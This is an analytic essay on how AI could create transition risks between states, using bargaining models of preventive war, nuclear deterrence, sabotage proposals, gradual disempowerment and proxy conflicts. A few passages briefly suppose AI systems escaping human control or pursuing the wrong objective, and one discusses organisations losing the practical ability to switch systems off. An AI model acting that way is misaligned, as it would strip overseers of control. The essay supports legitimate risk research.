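# Transition risks from AI in the international system, and how social scientists can study them early

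## What is a transition risk in the international system?

The international system consists of the world's states and other powerful actors, and the relations of power, trade and threat between them. It includes missiles and trade flows. An international order is narrower, consisting of the rules, institutions and expectations by which those actors regulate their relations. Examples include arms control treaties, tariff rules and the shared expectation that nuclear powers will avoid fighting each other.

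A transition risk is a danger that arises while one international order is replacing another, as distinct from the dangers of the new order itself. Artificial intelligence (AI) could create such risks by shifting power and wealth between states faster than governments can revise the arrangements that keep them at peace.

If state A is much stronger than its neighbour B, the two can live in peace because B gives way in most disputes and neither expects to gain by fighting. The same is true, with the roles reversed, if B is much stronger. But if power shifts from A to B within a few years, A can see that it will soon be the weaker state, and it may prefer to fight now rather than rely on a promise that B will later have no need to keep. Comparing only the situations before and after the shift would miss this danger.

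Analysts going back to Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the power shifts that follow from it, as a cause of war, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and the far more capable superintelligence that might follow. They also discuss the danger that the first state to reach superintelligence could come to rule the rest, ending the condition in which no authority stands above states. That would be a danger of the resulting order rather than of the transition, because it would remain even if the change had been peaceful and taken a century.

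### Does the length of the change matter?

Writers on global catastrophe similarly distinguish state risks from step risks. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from staying in some condition. It accumulates over time, so an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which the entry also calls a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. According to the entry, the total risk of a step does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so whether to prolong or hurry it varies from risk to risk.

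That idea was developed with human extinction and comparable disasters in mind. It is a doubtful starting point for relations between states, because the length of a change affects the risk in two opposing ways. A longer change allows more years in which a crisis can break out, while a shorter one packs more change into each year and leaves diplomats, generals and legislators less time to adjust, which should make each year more dangerous.

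In a hypothetical shift in power that takes 20 years, a 0.5 per cent chance of war each year gives a total chance of about 10 per cent. If the same shift takes 5 years and the yearly chance rises in proportion, to 2 per cent, the total is still about 10 per cent. If the yearly chance rises to 4 per cent, the total is about 18 per cent. If it rises only to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 5 per cent, making the faster shift safer. People who fear rapid AI progress for its speed are therefore assuming that the yearly danger grows more than in proportion to the speed of change, which is a claim about politics that needs its own evidence.

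### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk often divide harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that both categories identify only the last cause in a chain. They add a third category, structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors, even without misuse or an accident by any one of them.

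Europe's railways in 1914 are one example. On one prominent reading, their schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive states into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how a technology could contribute to war while working exactly as its designers intended.

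We can tell the classes of risk apart by asking how much safer the world would be if one person had behaved differently. Misuse is less likely if a malicious user loses the motive or the means, and an accident is less likely if an engineer takes more care. Such a change leaves a structural risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it is often more useful to study the steepness of the slope than whatever set the snow moving.

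AI and the structure of the international system affect each other. The clearest case of AI altering the structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI allowed one state to track another's submarines and mobile missiles, even a purely defensive rival might feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost them, and the war that followed might not involve any AI system.

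Structure can also shape AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A regulator can change incentives like these within a country, but no such authority exists between countries. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage from the weapons' "machine speed".

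The Uber case is hard to classify neatly, since a technical setting, an engineer's choice and commercial pressure all contributed to one death. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, keep accident, misuse and structure and add a fourth, "agential" class, for AI systems that work out their own strategies towards an objective and may end up pursuing the wrong one. The structural class is useful mainly because it widens the search for causes and remedies. It draws attention to treaties, norms and institutions that shift everyone's behaviour together, and studying it requires historians and social scientists, who have long examined how wars and other disasters happen without anybody wanting them.

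Structural risk and transition risk overlap, but the first term refers to a risk's cause and the second to the period in which it arises. If AI gave cyberattackers a permanent edge over defenders, governments would feel constant pressure to break into each other's networks first. That risk would be structural, and it could outlast any transition by generations. If an army rushed an unreliable targeting system into service because a rival was about to do the same, it might suffer an ordinary accident, but the risk would be a transition risk if it faded as the technology matured. Preventive war, begun by a state that expects to be weaker later, is both a structural risk and a transition risk.

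### Known odds and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where the odds are known or can be calculated. A casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel, for example, and an insurer can work out the odds of a house fire from its records. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can calculate the odds.

Most real problems mix randomness and ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. A player has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Since one of the three visible sides has a star, 1/3 is a fair guess for the chance of rolling one. But the player has firm evidence of only one star among the six sides, which supports no more than 1/6 confidence that a star will come up. The three hidden sides might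 all have stars, so 4/6 is also plausible. The roll itself is random, but the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance, and the player can close it only by looking at the hidden sides.

Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics, so methods built for randomness often work there. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates for the large-scale dangers of AI, and that a single probability conceals how large it is. His example is an estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction through AI by 2100, from a group of experts concerned about the risk. He shows that this figure fits two very different states of knowledge, which a government would want to tell apart. In the first, the evidence leaves no ignorance, with 25 per cent of the weight on catastrophe and 75 per cent against it. In the second, the weights are 0.1 per cent for and 0.3 per cent against, and the remaining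 99.6 per cent is ignorance.

The research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system are related, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that, for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the events that might occur, so deep uncertainty here also covers the list of possible outcomes. The effect of AGI on international politics clearly fits this description. Rendall and colleagues call it "very hard to predict", because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond.

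### The argument in five premises

The case for studying transition risks from AI can be laid out as a chain of premises, with the question that tests each.

1. AI may change quickly what states, firms and armed forces are able to do. The speed at which earlier technologies spread is one test, and the record of forecasts about AI is another.
2. Institutions adjust slowly. What happened in earlier technological revolutions tests this.
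3. The gap between the two creates dangers. This depends on whether a fast shift in power can cause a war that a slow one would not, and on which risks come from changes other than the great-power balance.
4. Analysts cannot name many of these dangers in advance. The test is why such risks are hard to foresee, and how well experts have predicted them.
5. Researchers can still study some of the dangers before they mature. Scenarios, crisis games and early-warning methods each have to prove that they can help.

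People disagree most about the first premise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into three camps. The first regards present AI as largely hype from investors and commentators. The second regards it as a powerful but normal technology, like steam or electricity, whose effects arrive over decades as organisations restructure around it. The third expects increasingly autonomous systems that may exceed human abilities and escape human control. The first camp can reject the whole argument at this premise, but the second can do so less easily, because states may adopt AI at different rates, which also shifts the balance of power, though more slowly.

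The requirements for an international agreement support the second premise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance, and political means of punishing violators. States met these requirements for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but they seldom do so quickly.

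The third premise does not follow from the first two. A fast change might be peaceful, and might even help. Rendall and colleagues allow that AI-driven growth could ease tensions, and that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries bind themselves to their promises. Anyone who asserts the third premise has to show how the gap leads to the harm.

The avalanche example suggests how researchers can study dangers that no one can name, which would reconcile the last two premises. A surveyor can measure a slope without knowing which skier will set off an avalanche, and a political scientist can likewise study the conditions under which states misjudge each other without knowing what the crisis will be about. How much of the danger can be studied this way is an open question, and the fifth premise covers only "some" of it.

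### How fast AI capability is moving

Measurements of the pace of AI progress are relevant only to the first premise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The GPT-5 estimate and the doubling time need some caution, because a METR correction in March 2026 cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a longer doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

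METR has since run out of long enough tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". This lower bound doesn't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). In another analysis from September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

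These are narrow measures of capability, and they do not measure political effect. A model that does well on the entrance test for American law schools has not shown that it can practise law, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. A model may also solve a hard problem once and then fail on a similar one. What a ministry or an army can do with AI also depends on its staff, its procedures and its willingness to rely on the system. The effect on other states depends on what their governments believe about all this, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. So two governments could look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions about which of them is gaining.

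## Why could a fast shift in power cause a war that a slow one would not?

A well-known model of war shows how doubling the speed of a power shift could more than double the danger in each year. If power shifts gradually, the rising state can keep the peace with a series of concessions, but if the same shift happens at once, it may be unable to concede enough.

The model starts from the point in Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree on the likely outcome without a war. Suppose state A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a territory from state B, and a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 56 per cent of the territory to A on average (0.7 × 0.8) and 24 per cent to B. Both would prefer any split that gives A between 56 and 76 per cent to war. An explanation of war therefore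 has to show what keeps the two sides from such a split, and Fearon argued that the usual explanations do not. One is that no world government stops states from fighting. Another is that a declining state would rather fight now than later, but this doesn't explain why the rising state, which doesn't want a war while it is still weak, doesn't offer its rival a better deal.

Fearon found two convincing explanations for why states fight instead of making a deal. Leaders may know things about their own strength that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. He thought a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, was possible but less compelling. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that this third explanation is also a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible territory, with the odds set to match each side's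 chance of winning a war. Both would avoid the losses of fighting, and the only obstacle is that the loser might refuse to honour the draw.

### Private information

Suppose B must make A an offer without knowing how strong A is. B thinks A is equally likely to have a 40 per cent or an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and war again destroys a fifth of the territory. A weak A will accept 32 per cent of the territory, but a strong A will fight for anything less than 64 per cent. If B offers 64 per cent, it is sure of peace and keeps 36 per cent. If it offers 32 per cent, it keeps 68 per cent when A is weak and can expect 16 per cent from war when A is strong, for an average of 42 per cent. B therefore does better with the low offer, even though it brings a 50 per cent chance of war. A strong A could announce its strength, but a weak A would also claim to be strong to get a better offer.

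AI could make this problem worse. In an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps explains that AI is harder to count than missiles because much of the progress is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and because commercial developers lead it on timetables that governments do not set. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems, so that both sides expected to win. It is also hard for a state to prove its strength when that strength consists of secret ways into the other side's networks, because a demonstration would help the victim close them.

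Private information cannot explain every war. In the example, B would always buy A off if it knew A's strength, so learning more about an opponent should lead to peace. Powell argues that the opposite happened in Europe in the 1930s. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it found out. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

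### The commitment problem

The second explanation works even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. They value next year's prize at δ times this year's, where the discount factor δ is less than 1, so getting the whole prize every year forever is worth 1/(1−δ) today. The winner of a war would take the whole prize permanently. The declining state's chance of winning is p this year and p′ from next year on, and it would lose a one-time amount c by fighting.

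If the declining state fights now, it can expect

p/(1−δ) − c.

If it waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole prize, 1. From next year the rising state is stronger, and will concede only what its rival could get by fighting at that point, which is p′/(1−δ) − c. The best possible peace is therefore worth

1 + δ[p′/(1−δ) − c].

The declining state prefers war if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) and rearranging gives the condition for preventive war:

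p − δp′ > (1−δ) + (1−δ)²c.

With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the right side is 0.11. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.50 in a single year, the left side is 0.60 − 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.15, which is more than 0.11, so there is a war. If the same fall is spread over four yearly steps of 0.025, the left side never exceeds 0.0825 and there is peace.

The table gives the share of each year's prize that the declining state must receive in order not to fight.

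| Year | Gradual shift: chance of winning | Gradual shift: share needed | Sudden shift: chance of winning | Sudden shift: share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.725 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.700 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.650 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 onwards | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the gradual case, the rising state can compensate its rival out of each year's prize. In the sudden case, it would have to hand over 1.4 prizes in the first year, when there is only one. It would promise to hand over the missing 0.4 later, since it would lose more in a war. But its rival knows that by then the rising state will be the stronger one and will have no reason to keep the promise.

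The risk of war can therefore grow out of proportion to the speed of the shift. With these numbers, the declining state's chance of winning can fall from 0.60 by 5 percentage points a year without a war, but a fall of 6 points in the first year causes one immediately. Real governments do not know such numbers precisely, so the threshold would be less sharp, but a slightly faster shift could still make war much more likely.

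Slow institutions lower the threshold at which a shift in power causes war. The example assumes that the rising state can hand over a whole year's prize at once. If negotiation and ratification took so long that it could hand over only half, the right side of the condition would fall to 0.06, and even the gradual shift would end in war.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

War starts more easily in this example than in some other versions of the model, because the example assumes that the rising state drives the hardest possible bargain once it is strong. Powell's general condition lets the declining state receive everything beyond what the rising state could get by fighting. If war costs each side 1, the threshold for war then rises from 0.11 to 0.29. A fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.50 would no longer be enough to cause war. It would have to drop to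 about 0.34 within the year.

The model's result depends even more on how it counts the losses from war. A one-time loss is small compared with an endless stream of prizes, so very patient states will fight over even a slight shift in power. Powell thinks it more natural to suppose that war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. War then occurs only if the declining state's chance of winning would fall by more than d/(1−d), however patient the two sides are. That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the stakes, and 50 points if it destroys a third. If war destroys half or more, no shift in power is large enough, because even a state going from certain victory to certain defeat would do better to accept its decline. A nuclear war might well be that destructive, so how the model applies to the United States and China depends heavily on whether nuclear deterrence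 survives.

Powell finds the same mechanism in two situations that are less obviously power shifts. One is when attacking first gives an advantage, because a state that negotiates instead gives its rival the chance to attack and so suddenly loses power. The other is a dispute over something that makes its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because a concession today weakens a state in every later negotiation. Taiwan could be a dispute of this kind, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and whoever controlled the chip plants would have an advantage in building AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

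He also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If a state has to arm forever to deter an attack, it may decide that fighting once is cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". An AI race that required enormous spending every year could raise the same worry.

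History does not fit the model perfectly. A rising state should want to keep the peace while its position improves, yet Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the same two political scientists, also amends the model, in a way that is particularly relevant to AI. They observed that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see the investment, its threat to attack deters the project and peace holds. If it cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal its new power only once it is in place, and a nervous rival may attack a state that was building nothing. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

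AI falls between these two cases. In his essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that governments can track much of the computing power behind frontier AI, because few firms make the chips and large data centres need a lot of construction and electricity. But it is harder to find out who controls a data centre in another country or what its chips are doing, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. A rival might therefore see the investment but not know how far it has shifted the balance.

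### Could AI shift power that quickly?

Forecasts of pace in the RAND and Perry World House volume differ widely. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armed forces would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Kreps assumes 15 to 30 years. If Brundage is right about the technology and Mueller is right about absorption, a sudden jump in capability would still reach the battlefield gradually, and the rising state would have some time to offer concessions. In the model, the risk of war depends on how much each side's chance of winning changes from year to year, and that change may lag well behind progress in the laboratory.

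Brundage fears that governments would act before AI had changed warfare. A state might believe that a rival was close to an AI that could disable its nuclear deterrent, or to an economy growing so fast that it could never catch up. It might also believe that it had very little time to act, because AI companies regularly gain or lose ground in weeks or months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more important.

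Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

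AI could also leave less time for diplomacy. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems react to one another and do serious damage before anyone can intervene. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker state might automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Neither danger requires a shift in power, because the problem is a lack of time to bargain. Mueller, by contrast, considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence comes from crises in which people had at least some time to think, so it offers limited reassurance about much faster systems.

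### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argues in the same volume that AI is unlikely to shift the balance between nuclear powers in the way that matters most. In his account, a state whose nuclear weapons could survive an attack does not need to match its rival's economy or army to be secure. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. So even if AGI made one country vastly richer, it could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

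To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon explains why both would be extremely hard. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make this harder with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, it could put its missile submarines in a large lake. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

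In the model's terms, Fearon disputes that p would fall far, to p′. If he is right, getting to AGI first would not let a state overrun its rival, so the rival has much less reason to attack beforehand. His argument is persuasive about deliberate wars of conquest between well-armed nuclear powers, but it leaves several dangers in place, some of which he acknowledges. States might have to change their nuclear forces quickly to keep them safe, which would itself be risky. In a severe crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. AI could also help a state seize disputed territory that its opponent did not consider worth a nuclear war. Fearon discusses a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

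Mueller emphasises that a deterrent also has to look safe to the government that relies on it. Fearon's countermeasures could exist and still fail to prevent a war if a frightened government did not trust them. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely for much the same reason that he trusts the countermeasures, which is that an attacker could not be confident the strike would work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

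Another proposal would use the threat of attack to prevent a sudden shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tried to become solely dominant in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. No state would try, because each would know that its rivals would respond this way.

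For this to work, rivals have to notice the attempt in time, be able to stop it, and do so without starting the war they hoped to avoid. Critics doubt that these conditions can be met. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Mueller's essay describes many targets, from chip factories and power lines to the models themselves and the people who build them. That gives an attacker plenty of choice, but it also lets a defender spread out its programme and keep copies, so sabotage might only delay it. A covert attack may be hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation. A state may also attempt sabotage that takes few resources, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

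The proposal also assumes that the state behind in the race would want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American firms make the discoveries and then put them to better use. If China hoped to steal the research, it would have little reason to wreck it.

Brundage would make the threats conditional on rules. He proposes common safety and security standards, inspectors who check how large amounts of computing power are used, and penalties ranging from trade restrictions to military action in extreme cases. A state would then know in advance what could provoke an attack, whereas under a general threat of sabotage it would have to guess when its research began to look like a bid for dominance. Such a system could also ease the commitment problem, because a rising state that promised restraint could show that it was keeping its promise. But the system would take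 years to build, and Brundage says work on it is moving more slowly than AI.

### Could a faster race be safer?

Kreps, by contrast, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when each government knows powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close its rivals are. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer development to move quickly and openly, and hopes AGI would then help governments foresee how a rival would react to a threat or a blockade.

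Kreps and Brundage worry about partly different causes of war. Brundage fears that a state will attack before it falls behind, as in the commitment problem, and that competitors will neglect safety in their hurry. Kreps is concerned with private information, and disputes that speed itself makes the transition dangerous. She has a point, because a faster transition would shorten the period in which states are ignorant of each other's progress, leaving less time for mistakes. But her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress, yet admits that a state that revealed its progress while its rival kept quiet could put itself at a disadvantage. A hurried race might well give both sides more reason for secrecy.

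Complete openness would not remove the commitment problem. In the worked example, both states know each other's strength exactly, and the sudden shift still leads to war. If AI did change the military balance within a year or two, the declining state might learn from better information exactly how little time it had left.

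## Which risks come from changes other than the great-power balance?

AI could make the world more dangerous even if the United States and China stayed equally strong. It could change how much governments need their own citizens, how much influence companies have abroad, which countries depend on foreign computing, and how smaller states fight. Some of these changes might take decades, so they are worth worrying about even if AGI doesn't arrive suddenly.

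### States that need their citizens less

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this need may do more than elections to make governments look after their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

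AI could break this link if it did a large share of the work that people do now. Governments would then collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they would have less to gain by educating their citizens and less to lose by ignoring them. If AI also ran much of the police and army, a government could predict and stop protests more easily, and it would not need soldiers willing to suppress them.

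Kulveit and colleagues start by forecasting that AI will affect labour differently from earlier automation. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through many waves of automation. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work.

Some evidence for the later steps comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tax their citizens little. Their governments can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay no tax tend to be less involved in politics. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), a review of the research, also links resource wealth to poor governance, corruption and conflict.

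*Position* (2026) extends the comparison to AI and proposes taxing tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, before governments lose interest in their citizens' welfare. But it wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies are a better example of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may stay comfortable but lose influence over decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even their basic needs in a rich economy.

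The comparison with oil could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so citizens who hold power before the money arrives may be able to keep that power. On the other hand, oil states still rely on human soldiers and officials, and no past government has been able to do without them.

Competition between states could make it hard to stop handing defence and economic planning over to AI, because a country that kept people in charge of them might fall behind one that didn't. AI surveillance could also lead to more wars if it kept more dictatorships built around one person in power. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites research showing that these dictatorships are more likely than other governments to start military disputes. However, the same tools might also strengthen better governments.

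Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens the problem but omit the resistance that could reverse it. People who were losing their jobs and influence would presumably organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The outcome depends largely on whether citizens act while governments still need them.

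Resistance could also make the transition more violent. Jedlička compares AI to a rumour about a bank. Such a rumour can make a financially sound bank fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may start a serious conflict long before AI could do so.

Researchers can study disempowerment before it is complete by testing whether people could still take back the work they have given to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests this test because an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off after losing the staff who could replace it. A tax office, for instance, could try running for a week without AI. Backup systems, retained expertise and rehearsals all make it easier to take the work back.

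### Companies with international power

A small number of companies control most of the leading AI research in the United States, and they make some decisions that governments would normally make about a powerful military technology. One is whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this choice affects people in other countries. When a company publishes the weights, foreign armies and criminals get the model at the same time as everyone else, and the company cannot take it back. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, notes that users can remove such a model's safeguards with basic further training. Supporters of open release reply that keeping models private would concentrate power in a few companies and armed forces.

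Kai He, Anders Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, use the term "systems transition" for a change in who the main international actors are. They think AI could cause one by giving companies, campaign groups and wealthy individuals a larger role in global governance. *AI World Order* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, argues that AI erodes state sovereignty and international law by concentrating geopolitical power in large technology companies and giving new tools to other groups outside government.

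The possible harms from this are easier to describe than to document. Arms control treaties bind states, so a government might promise restraint and then find that a company in its territory doesn't comply. A rival might also assume that the company was acting on the government's orders. But states control the electricity, land and courts that companies need, and Kai He and colleagues expect powerful states to use AI to strengthen their own position. Companies may also have limited control over their products. Kempkey and colleagues report that Russia's Lancet attack drones recognise targets with the help of modules from Nvidia, an American company.

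### Dependence on other countries' computing power

A country without enough advanced chips and data centres will have to rent AI from abroad. If its hospitals, banks and army come to rely on that service, the supplier's government could threaten to cut it off during an unrelated dispute. The country might be legally free to end the arrangement but have no workable alternative. It could also lose tax revenue if foreign AI replaced its workers, because the profits would be earned abroad. Its government would then have less money and less reason to listen to its citizens.

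This argument rests mostly on analogy with other kinds of dependence. Armenia, for example, relied on Russia for its security, but Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine when Azerbaijan launched a military operation in 2023. Armenia has since turned towards the West. A country that relies on a foreign power for AI could likewise find that its supplier has other priorities in a crisis.

Dependence is also a problem for strong countries. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that even the leading AI powers will keep relying on outside resources and other countries, and that this will make it hard for them to turn an advantage in AI into dominance. Kempkey and colleagues report an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. The risk depends on how easily each side could replace the other. A small country with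 two competing suppliers and engineers who could switch between them would be much safer than one with a single supplier and no engineers.

### Small wars that draw in great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers, but these powers could also be drawn into wars that others are fighting. Kempkey and colleagues study conflicts other than those between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars (where outside powers support opposing sides). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most of any year in its data, which begin in 1946.

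For direct escalation, they multiply four quantities: how often small wars occur, the share in which great powers back opposing sides, the share of those that come under pressure to escalate, and the share of those that diplomacy fails to calm. They don't estimate these quantities, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the model. If the three shares are 20, 10 and 5 per cent, one small war in 1,000 leads to a great-power war. If AI raised them to 30, 15 and 10 per cent, 4.5 in 1,000 would. The last change alone, with diplomacy succeeding 90 per cent of the time instead of 95, would double the risk.

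The South China Sea is their most worrying case, because Chinese pressure on Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines. The Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, and none led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. If there were 50 such wars and each had a 3 per cent chance of leading to a direct war, there would still be about a one in five chance that none did.

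Kempkey and colleagues attribute the record to good crisis management rather than low risk. They note that American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. These alarms show that the Cold War was dangerous, but not that proxy wars made it so. A more relevant study examined 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending allies, and found that the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41 per cent of them.

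Cold War leaders had direct lines to each other and usually had hours to decide. AI might reduce that protection if an autonomous weapon hit a great power's forces by mistake, or if faked recordings made it harder to establish what had happened. But AI might also improve early warning and communication. Proxies can keep great powers from fighting each other directly. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much worse when it abandoned that approach and invaded in 2022.

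Small wars may also damage relations between great powers more gradually. In the Sahel, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Cheap drones could make it easier for one foreign protector to replace another. Disinformation in these wars might leave great powers less able to trust what they hear in a later crisis. The realignment in the Sahel is already happening, but the effect of these wars on great-power crises is a hypothesis.

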